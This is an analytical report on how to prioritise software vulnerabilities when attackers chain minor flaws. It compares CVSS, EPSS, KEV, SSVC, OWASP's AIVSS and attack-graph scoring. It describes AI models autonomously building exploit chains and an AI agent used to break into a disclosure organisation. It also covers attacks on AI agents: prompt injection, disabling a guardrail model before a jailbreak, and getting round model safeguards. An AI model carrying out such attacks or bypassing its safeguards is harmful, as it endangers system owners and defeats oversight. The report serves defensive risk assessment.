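The logging flaw amplified these attacks by making victims less likely to notice an intruder who was already inside. A combined CVSS score would not show this, because FIRST's rule takes the most severe impact from any link. A chain that already gives an attacker full control gets the same score with or without the logging flaw.

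The 4.3 belongs to a flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets staff reach a company's network from outside. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA to federal agencies* that attackers combined three flaws in the device. The first let an attacker bypass the login and run code. The second, the low-scored one, involved predictable identifiers and let a logged-in user upload a file. The third, scored 7.0 in Intruder's *CVE-2026-111357* (2026), gave someone with local access more privileges. The attackers stole credentials and searched for administrators' passwords and disk recovery keys. Volexity, the firm that discovered the attack, concluded that the attackers were preparing to spread through the victim's network.

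CISA added both low-scored flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in late October, along with the third Ivanti flaw.

| Flaw | Score | Added to the catalogue | Deadline for US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlogged operations in ESXi (CVE-2026-41709) | 2.7, Low | 28 October | 11 November |
| Predictable identifiers in Ivanti's device (CVE-2026-118527) | 4.3, Medium | 30 October | 13 November |
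| Privilege escalation in Ivanti's device (CVE-2026-111357) | 7.0, High | 30 October | 2 November, with a check for signs of intrusion |

Alum calls the 4.3 flaw the bridge between the other two, which would make it necessary for the attack. But the login flaw already let an attacker run code, so the attacker may have had another way to reach the third flaw. Neither Alum nor Zorz reports a test of the attack without the 4.3 flaw.

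These cases confirm that attackers use low-scored flaws, but they are weaker evidence for fixing such flaws sooner. Warp Panda exploited the ESXi flaw months before Broadcom released a fix, and attackers used the two Ivanti flaws in the table before Ivanti fixed them. Customers could not have stopped these attacks by installing updates in a different order, because faster patching helps only against attacks that come after a fix is released.

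Alum makes a broader claim from one week of news. Of five flaws Suriq covered that attackers were exploiting or probing, four had low scores, a low vendor rating or no score. The count depends on how Alum classifies them. WordPress rates one of the four, a flaw in its own software, Low, but the security firm Wordfence scores it 8.1. Another, a Drupal flaw, has no score. Only the other two, the ESXi and Ivanti flaws, have low CVSS scores. The count also leaves out a second Ivanti flaw, scored 7.0, that attackers used in the same chain.

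Alum contrasts the five with two flaws that scored 9.8 and had no reported attacks. One, a Linux flaw, lets a stranger take full control of some servers over the network. An AI model had already built a working attack on it in a laboratory. A company would have had good reason to fix it before the ESXi flaw, even though only the ESXi flaw had victims by then.

None of the exploited flaws was in an AI product. The evidence that minor flaws in AI products combine into serious attacks still comes mainly from researchers' demonstrations, such as those on vLLM and Anthropic's Git server.

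### How cheaply AI builds attacks

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which details its tests of a model it had released only to selected partners. The researchers put the model in an isolated environment with a program's source code, asked it in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it run experiments. They started separate copies on different files to get varied results. Mythos Preview found almost all of its vulnerabilities without further human help. It combined four vulnerabilities in one attack on a web browser, and two to four at a time in attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

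A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, is the best example of a minor bug that became serious in combination. The AI model Mythos Preview found that OpenBSD's networking code failed to check one end of a range of numbers, a bug that Carlini and colleagues call "typically harmless". The model also found a second bug, in code that normally could not run because it required a number to meet two contradictory conditions. The missing check let an attacker choose a number so extreme that the computer's arithmetic overflowed and both conditions appeared true. Together, the bugs let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary network connections.

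The OpenBSD bugs had an impact only in combination, so an analyst who saw only the missing check would have had no impact to score. The vulnerability had been there for 27 years. Anthropic ran the search a thousand times for under $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other bugs. The run that found the OpenBSD bugs cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

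Not all of Anthropic's "chains" combine flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly models could attack vulnerabilities that a vendor had just patched. They gave each model Windows components from before and after 21 patches, Microsoft's public advisories and a low-privilege account on a test machine. The models had no source code and got three attempts at each vulnerability. Mythos Preview crashed the machine using 18 of the vulnerabilities and gained full control using 8. Those 8 attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

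Xiao and colleagues call these attacks full chains because each involved several steps, such as reading memory, changing it and then gaining privileges. But they also checked that each attack stemmed from the one vulnerability they had assigned. The result therefore shows how cheap it has become to exploit a single known flaw, but not how cheap it has become to combine several.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports two other tests of this kind. In ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 patched vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Mythos Preview ran its own code using 21 of them. The only other model to succeed did so with 2. In ExploitGym, which covers 898 vulnerabilities in many programs, Mythos Preview succeeded with 157, given two hours per task and with some of the programs' defences switched off. An attacker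 needs a working exploit for each link in a chain, so models with this ability make chains easier to build. The tests don't measure the harder task of noticing that two flaws can be combined.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) describes five attacks by an unreleased Anthropic model in October, on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The Chrome attack used four flaws. The first corrupted memory when a user opened a malicious page, and the second let the attacker take control of the process that displays the page. The third leaked the memory layout of a more privileged process, and the fourth let the attacker use that information to run code outside the browser's protections. Anthropic says the work needed little human involvement but does not say what people did at each step, so it is unclear how much expert time the attacks took.

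Anthropic reported 62 flaws to Google that received CVE identifiers, all rated High or Critical. The four in the Chrome attack were probably among them. If so, even the memory leak, the same kind of flaw as vLLM's, was rated at least High, and a company that fixed flaws in order of severity would have prioritized all four. The Chrome attack is good evidence that AI can build chains cheaply, but not that minor flaws matter.

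Anthropic's process favours severe flaws, so the absence of minor flaws from its findings isn't evidence that they don't matter. Carlini and colleagues describe a last step in which a copy of the model discards reports of minor problems that would affect very few users. Anthropic then sends the most severe of the remaining findings to human reviewers. This avoids overwhelming software maintainers with reports, but it also removes many flaws that might have served as links in a chain of exploits.

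Attackers have also used AI to combine flaws. *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (Zorz, 2026) cites the security firm Dream's account of a China-linked campaign in which AI helped attackers take over 25 firewalls. They combined two flaws in the programming language PHP with one in the Linux kernel. In another attack in 2026, an AI agent chained two flaws in Zammad, a helpdesk program, to break into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose volunteers warn organisations about vulnerable systems.

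An attacker's costs may be higher than Anthropic's. When Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's public models, they switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. An attacker would have to get round them or use a different model. Still, at a few thousand dollars per exploit, costs could rise a lot before an attack on a large company stopped being worthwhile.

### What earlier repair would displace

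Even if attackers can combine minor flaws with little effort, an organisation shouldn't necessarily repair all of them sooner. Repair teams have limited time, so repairing one flaw sooner delays another. A company that can fix 20 of its 100 flaws this month will choose the same 20 if it treats all 100 as one step more urgent.

Attackers will also never use most of the flaws that such a policy would promote, since few known vulnerabilities have exploits, as FIRST points out. Defenders of the four-step argument can reply that exploits used to take weeks of expert work, and that AI may raise the share of flaws that have them. But if that share rose for all flaws, it would be a reason to make every repair faster, not to change their order.

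Fixing low-scored flaws first makes sense if it prevents a larger expected loss than fixing high-scored ones. As an invented example, suppose a team can spend a month fixing either 10 high-scored flaws or 100 low-scored ones, and each flaw that attackers use costs the company 100. If attackers would use 5% of the high-scored flaws, fixing those prevents an expected loss of 10 × 0.05 × 100 = 50. Fixing the low-scored flaws prevents a larger loss only if attackers would use more than 0.5% of them.

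| Share of low-scored flaws that attackers would use | Loss prevented by fixing 100 of them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | High-scored flaws |
| 0.5% | 50 | Equal |
| 1% | 100 | Low-scored flaws |

Attackers used at least two low-scored flaws in the cases from autumn 2026. Those cases don't show how many others the attackers could have used but didn't, so we can't work out the real share from them.

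The trade-off is less severe for customers who receive fixes in bundles. NCSC (2026), the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, lists the five flaws in Broadcom's July advisory with scores of 9.8, 9.8, 9.3, 7.6 and 2.7. A customer who updated all the affected products because of the critical flaws would have fixed the logging flaw at the same time. Vendors face the full trade-off because they have to write each fix. For a hosted product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, only the order in which the vendor fixes flaws matters.

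FIRST rejects the argument's first step as a way of using CVSS, because it expects customers to adjust base scores before using them to set priorities. In one of its examples, a flaw in a network device scores 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 if a firewall protects the device, and to 7.7 if the company also has a system that recognises and blocks the attack.

Chains make such reductions less reliable. The Ivanti device sits at the edge of a company's network, and an attacker who controls it may be able to reach systems that the firewall otherwise protects. A company that had lowered the scores of its internal flaws because of the firewall would have to raise them again when its staff were busiest. FIRST recommends checking that a defence works before lowering a score because of it. For chains, the company should also check that the defence would still work if an attacker controlled the device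 next to it.

### Ranking by exploitation instead of severity

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Each day, its machine-learning model estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability with a published CVE entry in the next 30 days. The model learns from past exploitation which features make an attack more likely, such as the type of flaw, the vendor and whether exploit code is public. A company can then fix the most likely targets first.

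Even if each flaw in a queue has a low EPSS probability, the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them can be high. If a company has 500 flaws, each with an independent probability of 0.5%, that chance is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92%. However, this is the chance of an attack on any organization, because EPSS does not estimate whether attackers will choose a particular company.

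EPSS gave no warning about the ESXi flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-41709* (2026) shows an EPSS probability of under 1% and also notes that CISA has listed the flaw as exploited. Both can be correct, because a single espionage group can do serious damage to a few victims without producing the widespread activity that EPSS predicts best.

AI may also make predictions from past behaviour less accurate for a time. Microsoft publishes its own forecasts of exploitation, and had rated 14 of the 21 Windows vulnerabilities in Xiao and colleagues' test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the test machine with 13 of those 14 and gained full control with at least one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft calibrated its ratings to human researchers. EPSS can be updated with new data, but only after attackers have changed what they do.

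CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which dates from 2021, is based on evidence of exploitation rather than prediction. CISA adds a vulnerability when it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. The list is short enough for many organisations to treat every entry as urgent, and a low CVSS score does not keep a flaw off it. Its weakness is that flaws can be listed long after attackers start using them. Warp Panda was exploiting the ESXi flaw in early 2026, Broadcom fixed it in July, and CISA listed it 13 weeks after Broadcom's advisory. During those weeks, a customer who looked up the flaw would have found a CVSS score of 2.7 and no KEV entry.

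Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, who criticised the CVSS formula, proposed it in 2019. An analyst answers a few questions about a vulnerability, and each combination of answers leads to an action. CISA's June 2026 directive uses a tree of this kind with four questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out in full:

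- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalogue?
- Can untrusted people reach the system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Does the attack give total control of the software or only partial control?

The answers determine how long an agency has to fix the vulnerability.

| Exposed to the public? | Can attackers automate it? | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
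|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intrusion |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intrusion |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intrusion |

The ESXi flaw's 14-day deadline is consistent with partial control. If an agency's ESXi servers were not open to the public, as is normal, and attackers couldn't automate the attack, then on 27 October the agency could have left the flaw until the next major upgrade, but on 28 October it had two weeks to fix it.

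CISA promises to publish its answers to all the questions except the one about exposure, which depends on the agency. When the directive came out, Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had covered only 45.8% of CVE entries. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells its own answers, so it has an interest in the gap. Agencies without either source have to work out the answers themselves. One security executive told Mascellino that it was unclear who would make sure they did so properly.

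### Amplifiers that nobody has exploited yet

CISA lists a flaw in KEV only after attackers have exploited it, so KEV cannot provide warning of an amplifier before its first use. An entry can still help afterwards by naming the other flaws. Researchers disclosed the Linux kernel flaw from the firewall attacks in May. When CISA later added it to KEV, the agency noted that attackers could chain it with the two PHP flaws. This gave organisations that had put off fixing one of the three a reason to hurry.

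EPSS might give a high probability to an amplifier that resembles flaws attackers have used before. But it scores each CVE entry separately, not in pairs, and a company cannot enter which other flaws are on the same server. EPSS would score Flaw A, the hypothetical flaw that raises another attack's success rate from 5% to 60%, like a harmless bug.

SSVC comes closest, because of how it defines partial control. CERT/CC counts an attack as partial if it offers only a small chance of total control, so an amplifier that greatly increases that chance can change the answer from partial to total for the flaw it supports. In the vLLM attack, almost every attempt to exploit the memory corruption flaw would fail without the leaked address, so an analyst should record partial control. The leak raises the success rate to about one attempt in eight, which makes total control the better answer. For a public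 server and an attack that criminals can automate, that change shortens the deadline from 14 days to 3.

The shorter deadline applies to the memory corruption flaw, not the leak. In June, CISA judged the leak's own impact to be partial, so an agency would still have 14 days to fix it on the same server. This is sensible if the agency can fix the memory corruption flaw in 3 days. If it can't, it should close the leak first. The tree does not show that option, so the analyst has to know about both flaws to see it.

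The question about public exposure causes more trouble for AI agents. A stranger's text can reach Anthropic's Git server through any web page or document that the assistant reads. But the server often runs on a user's own computer, where no stranger can connect to it, so an analyst would probably answer that it isn't exposed. If attackers also can't automate the attack reliably, an agency may put off fixing the missing path check until the next major upgrade. The priority would be the same even if the flaw gave an attacker total control.

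CERT/CC defines exposure as whether untrusted people can access the system over a public network. The definition does not mention text that reaches a model indirectly, but an agency could decide to count that as exposure. The deadline for fixing a flaw like the missing path check would then be 60 days if the analyst judged that it gave an attacker partial control, and 14 days if total control. This would set earlier deadlines for fixing weak checks behind a model that reads strangers' text, without raising the priority of every low-scored flaw or requiring anyone to predict which attack comes first.

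It would not help with flaws that have no CVE identifier. EPSS, KEV and CISA's published answers all list vulnerabilities by that identifier, so the attack on Claude in Chrome appears in none of them. A company that uses the extension could still answer the tree's questions itself, but only if it had read about the attack elsewhere.

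## AIVSS: adding an agent's capabilities to the score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) takes the CVSS score of a flaw in an agent and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. The flaw is already dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an autonomous agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor.

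OWASP presented a draft of AIVSS at a conference in late 2025 and expected to publish version 1.0 in 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). Huang, one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). No later version had appeared by early December.

### Ten factors and two multipliers

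An analyst first scores the flaw with CVSS version 4.0, then rates ten characteristics of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in tests or non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud servers |
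| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Uses plain language for questions, not actions | Plain-language prompts drive its actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely |
| Opacity | Full logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
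| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on other roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex group |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code |

The ten ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10, which goes into two formulas:

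Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the flaw's own score and the maximum. The factor sum determines how much of that gap the agent's capabilities add to the score.

| Multiplier | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1.00 | Attackers are exploiting the flaw |
| Threat | 0.97 (default) | Exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists |
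| Threat | 0.50 | There is no known exploit |
| Mitigation | 1.00 (default) | Defences are absent or ineffective |
| Mitigation | 0.83 | Defences are incomplete, unreliable or untested |
| Mitigation | 0.67 | Defences work, and tests under realistic conditions confirm it |

OWASP gives two reasons for setting 0.97 so close to 1.00. Attacks on agents are often plain text that anyone can copy, and AI can turn a published description into a working exploit. Anthropic's tests on newly patched Windows flaws support the second reason. But because the gap is so small, evidence of real attacks can add at most 0.3 to an AIVSS score if an exploit is already public. Under CVSS 4.0, the same evidence would raise the score of vulnerability B, the Medium flaw in FIRST's chaining example, from 2.1 to 5.3.

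OWASP assumes there is no effective mitigation unless the analyst can show otherwise, because defences for agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. It sets the lowest mitigation factor at 0.67 because it believes no defence can fully suppress an agent's unpredictable behaviour. The factor reduces the whole score, including the part that comes from CVSS, so no flaw can score above 8.3 with partial mitigation or above 6.7 with strong mitigation. OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor", but one of its examples, with a CVSS score of 9.4, would fall to 6.6 if the agent had strong defences.

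### Four flaws in one agent

In the lowest-scoring of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The assistant rates 1 on language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 on autonomy, and 0 on the other three factors, for a factor sum of 6.5. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, with an existing exploit and no mitigation.

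Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

Other flaws in the same agent would score as follows, if the analyst kept the same ratings and multipliers.

| CVSS score | Uplift | AIVSS score | Change of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | None to Medium |
| 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 | Low to High |
| 5.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 | Medium to High |
| 8.5 | 0.9 | 9.4 | High to Critical |

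For this agent, the two formulas simplify to one:

AIVSS = 6.305 + 0.3695 × CVSS

The constant, 6.305, comes entirely from the agent. Any flaw with a CVSS score of at least 1.8 is rated High or above, and any with a score of at least 7.2 is rated Critical.

The CVSS score of 2.1 is doubtful. OWASP's analysts recorded active user interaction because the attacker has to converse with the assistant, but FIRST counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to take part, the CVSS score is 6.3 and the AIVSS score is 8.6. OWASP uses this flaw as its main example of a capable agent making a minor flaw serious, but it may not have been minor even before the agent's capabilities were considered.

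### Other flaws do not affect the uplift

CVSS gives a score of 0 to an amplifier that does nothing alone, such as the invented flaw A. The AIVSS formula raises that 0 to 6.3 in this agent, but it would do the same for a harmless bug that helps no attack. Flaw A would also keep its 6.3 if the vendor fixed flaw B, the only flaw that made A dangerous. The uplift depends on the agent's capabilities, and none of the ten factors covers which other flaws the agent has.

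The problem is worse in more capable agents. OWASP's example orchestrator, an agent that directs other agents, has a factor sum of 9.5. With the default multipliers, even a flaw with no impact would score 9.2 in that agent and count as Critical.

If two flaws share the same ratings and multipliers, AIVSS keeps them in the same order as CVSS but narrows the gap between their scores. The flaws with CVSS scores of 2.1 and 8.5 are 6.4 points apart, but their AIVSS scores are only 2.3 points apart. A team that repairs one agent's flaws in order of score would therefore fix them in the same order under either system, unless rounding created a tie.

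Findings can change order when they affect agents with different capabilities. OWASP says that the uplift can "significantly reshuffle" a list of findings and advises organisations to make repairs in AIVSS order, but only one pair changes places in its ten examples. A flaw that spreads errors between agents goes from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtakes an impersonation attack that goes from 7.4 to 9.3. Both are then Critical, and OWASP tells analysts to ignore differences within a band. The bigger change is that the scores bunch together, with seven of the ten examples rated Critical under AIVSS, compared with three under CVSS.

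Two flaws in the same agent could also get different factor sums, because OWASP's analysts rate each factor by its relevance to the scenario. This sometimes counts the flaw twice. In one example, the flaw leaves actions out of the logs, and the analysts give the agent a 1 for opacity for the same reason. In another, the flaw lets an agent keep an administrator's credentials from an earlier session, and the analysts also use this to justify a 1 for persistence. Tools can count twice as well, because OWASP wants the CVSS metrics for subsequent systems to cover everything the agent can reach through its tools.

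A second flaw can change a vulnerability's score through the mitigation factor. In the attack chain that Banerjee and colleagues built, the attacker disables a guardrail model before sending a jailbreak. An analyst scoring such a jailbreak alone might treat a well-tested guardrail as strong mitigation, which would reduce a score of 7.1 to 4.7, but one who knew the attacker could disable the guardrail would leave the score at 7.1. OWASP tells organisations to look for risks that arise from combinations of agents, tools and workflows when they reassess a system, but the formula doesn't help analysts find those combinations.

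### When to constrain the agent instead of patching the flaw

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises constraining the agent, for instance by giving it fewer tools, a shorter memory or closer human oversight. If the developer of the assistant in the worked example removed its memory and its ability to modify itself, its factor sum would fall from 6.5 to 4.5, and the flaw's score would fall from 7.1 to 5.5.

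OWASP adds that patching the flaw without constraining the agent will not materially reduce the risk AIVSS measures. This follows from the formula, since reducing the CVSS score from 2.1 to 0 still leaves 6.3. But a patch that removes the flaw completely leaves nothing to score, so the claim makes sense only for partial fixes.

OWASP's advice is sound for flaws that no patch can fully remove, such as a model's susceptibility to prompt injection. An agent with fewer tools can do less harm under any injection, including ones nobody has discovered yet. Constraints also help while users wait for a patch. Before Anthropic fixed its Git server, for example, a user could have disconnected the assistant's file-writing tool.

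For an ordinary programming error, a patch is usually better than constraining the agent. Anthropic could add the Git server's missing path check once, for everyone who updated, without removing anything users needed. Constraining the agent would have required each user to give up a useful feature.

AIVSS scores are also a poor guide to which constraint to choose, because they don't show what an attack chain needs in order to work. The Git server's unrestricted repository creation has a CVSS score of 6.5, so it would score 8.7 in an assistant with the same factor sum as the worked example. Removing the file-writing tool would break the chain that Cyata used to run an attacker's code, and if it lowered the tools rating from 1 to 0.5, the flaw's score would fall to 8.5. If the user instead limited the assistant's memory to one session, the persistence rating would fall by the same amount and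 the score would also be 8.5, but the chain would still work.

### Provisional constants and FIRST's extension rules

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank flaws, but the difference between 5 and 6 need not equal the difference between 9 and 10. OWASP therefore tells analysts not to average scores and to compare severity bands rather than decimals. But the AIVSS formulas add and multiply ratings that are themselves only ranks, which is what Spring, Hatleback and colleagues objected to in the older CVSS formula. The calculation also gives each factor equal weight, even though OWASP identifies autonomy, tools and language as the most important factors when an agent misuses its tools.

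The project's designers chose the 0.67 multiplier by consensus. OWASP calls it a "provisional anchor" and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work. It cites no data for any of the multiplier values and gives no reason for choosing 0.50 or 0.83. OWASP says scores should be only one of several inputs to a decision, and its team is also drafting an SSVC decision tree for agents.

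AIVSS scores can change a great deal between drafts. In August 2026, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, still used version 0.5. That version averages the CVSS score and the factor sum, then applies the two multipliers. In one configuration, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 scored 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. Version 0.8 would give the same threat 9.3, moving it from Medium to Critical with no change to the protocol. Anyone who publishes an AIVSS score should therefore state the version.

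AIVSS follows most of FIRST's rules for extending CVSS. It doesn't change the CVSS metrics or formulas, keeps its own factors separate, and adjusts a CVSS score to produce a result between 0 and 10. FIRST also wants an extension's metric values listed in a separate vector beside the CVSS one. But OWASP makes a single number the main output and lets the analyst decide whether to record the inputs.

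An AIVSS score is hard to act on without its inputs. A score of 7.1 could mean a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 in a capable agent, or a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1 in a program with no agent capabilities. OWASP would recommend constraining the agent in the first case, but the only remedy in the second is to fix the flaw.

### SkillVetBench's rating for chains

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, propose a score that does ask about combinations. It applies to skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities and often consist largely of plain-language instructions. A language model reads each skill and rates it from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

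- how easily a user's text can redirect the skill (IFR)
- how sensitive its data is (DG)
- how hard its actions are to undo (AI)
- how far the harm can spread (BR)
- how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills, called chain amplification (CA)

Score = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7

In one hypothetical example, a skill searches a mailbox and deletes the messages a user describes. It gets ratings of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, for a score of 7.2. The skill is rated 2 for chain amplification because it could be combined with another that sends data out. Without that rating, the score would be 5.7, so chain amplification moves the skill from Medium to High.

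The researchers compared their ratings with CVSS 4.0 scores on 100 skills, 78 of them malicious, from *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). The last column below shows the result of applying their formula to the average ratings in each category.

| Category | Mean CVSS score | Mean chain amplification (0 to 3) | Skill score from mean ratings |
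|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 2.11 | 6.6 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 2.19 | 6.3 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 2.00 | 6.2 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 2.00 | 5.7 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 1.90 | 5.2 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 2.00 | 5.1 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 1.80 | 5.1 |
| No issue | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.7 |

Harmless skills score 1.7, so this scale avoids the problem of rating a harmless bug 6.3 because it sits in a capable agent. Otherwise the pattern resembles that of AIVSS, with the malicious categories scoring higher and closer together than under CVSS but in almost the same order.

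The model bases the chain amplification rating on one skill's text, without running the skill or trying it with another. The rating is therefore an opinion about how much the skill could contribute to an attack chain, not an observation of one. An average near 2 also doesn't show that every malicious skill contributes, although Hossain and colleagues write that the averages confirm this. The averages for malicious categories differ by less than 0.4, so they are little help in judging which kinds of flaw are worst in combination. To measure that, researchers would have to run an attack with two skills together, with each one alone and with neither.

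The ratings also depend heavily on which model acts as judge. On the same labelled skills, Qwen2.5-32B classified 95% as vulnerable and gave a mean score of 5.06, while Mixtral-8x7B classified 35% as vulnerable and gave a mean of 1.74. These are old models, and current ones may agree more closely. Hossain and colleagues chose the formula's weights by hand instead of fitting them to data, although they report that equal weights change the scores very little.

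### The lack of tests against real attacks

No evidence shows that either scale's scores predict which flaws attackers will use or how much harm will follow. The test on 100 skills measured whether the system could recognise malicious skills, not whether it ranked them correctly. The result is also unclear, because Hossain and colleagues report no false alarms but a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms. OWASP's ten examples are invented scenarios, and OWASP is still asking users for feedback and case studies.

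*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) could supply some of the missing data. It contains 487 records of AI agent failures, including research demonstrations. It classifies 451 of them under OWASP's Agentic Top 10, a list of risks derived from the one in AIVSS. Of those, 350 fall under more than one risk, so failures with several contributing mechanisms seem common. But the classification doesn't show whether one mechanism enabled another, and the registry doesn't use it to measure severity.

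Researchers could score the flaws behind these incidents with both CVSS and AIVSS, then check which scores better match the harm. They would have to score the flaws without knowing the outcomes, or they might give higher ratings to agents that had already caused serious damage. They would also need a comparison group of unexploited flaws in similar agents. Without it, AIVSS could appear to predict attacks only because it gives high scores to nearly every flaw in a capable agent.

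## Scoring an attack path instead of a single flaw

Instead of rating the severity of a single flaw, as with CVSS or AIVSS, an analyst using attack-path scoring estimates the chance that an attacker could get something they want, such as a company's customer records, through any combination of flaws. A flaw's importance is how much repairing it lowers that chance, so an amplifier that does nothing alone can still rank high.

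### Attack trees and attack graphs

Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) popularised one way of drawing such attacks. The attacker's goal goes at the top of the tree, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches need every step beneath them to succeed, and others need only one. To read a company's email archive, for example, an attacker might steal an administrator's password or misuse the AI assistant that searches the archive. To misuse the assistant, the attacker has to both get instructions in front of it and then get the data out.

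An attack graph consists of states and steps. A state describes what the attacker has gained so far, such as access to the internal network. A step, usually exploiting a flaw, has preconditions and leads to a new state. A path is a series of steps that ends at the attacker's goal. Several paths can pass through the same state, so an analyst can see which flaws different attacks share.

### Calculating the chance of success

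If the steps of an attack path are independent, the path's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. For example, an attack that needs three independent steps, which succeed 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, has a 9% chance of success.

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

Now suppose an amplifier, a flaw that helps the attack but isn't required for it, raises the last step's success rate to 80%.

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

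The amplifier quadruples the attacker's chance of success, even if its own CVSS score is 0. The number of percentage points it adds depends on the rest of the path. If a new defence cut the first step's success rate to 10%, the amplifier would add 3 points instead of 27.

An attacker with several independent paths fails only if all of them fail. With success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, the chance of reaching the goal is

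1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *p*<sub>n</sub>)

In a second invented example, five paths lead to the same goal, and each succeeds 20% of the time. Four of them start with flaw S, which gets the attacker into an internal system half of the time. S has a low score because that system holds nothing valuable. Each of these four paths then needs its own second flaw, which works 40% of the time. The fifth path needs only flaw T, which has a critical score.

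The formula for independent paths gives 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. That is too high because an attacker who cannot exploit S loses four paths at once, so the calculation should count S only once.

Chance through S = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>) = 0.435

Chance overall = 1 − (1 − 0.435) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.548

| Flaw repaired | Attacker's remaining chance |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| One of the four second flaws | 51% |
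| T, with the critical score | 44% |
| S, with the low score | 20% |

A team that repaired flaws in order of score would start with T, although repairing S would help about three times as much.

### Probabilistic attack graphs at NIST and George Mason

The first programs for this kind of analysis listed every sequence of steps, and the number of states grew exponentially with the size of the network. Later researchers avoided this growth by assuming that attackers never lose access they have gained, according to Singhal and Ou's NIST report, *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (2011).

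These graphs showed which attacks were possible but not which were likely. Singhal and Ou therefore gave each exploit a success rate based on its complexity in CVSS version 2: 0.2 for High, 0.6 for Medium and 0.9 for Low. In their main example, an attacker wants to control a company's database server and can reach it from either the public web server or an employee's workstation. Each of the three machines has a known vulnerability. The attack on the workstation also needs an employee to open a malicious page, which Singhal and Ou give an 80% chance.

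Chance of controlling the web server or a workstation = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.776

Chance of controlling the database = 0.776 × 0.6 = 0.47

Patching the web server lowers the database's risk only to 0.43, although the web server's vulnerability has a score of 7.6. Patching the workstations lowers the risk to 0.12, as does blocking their connection to the database, which needs no patch.

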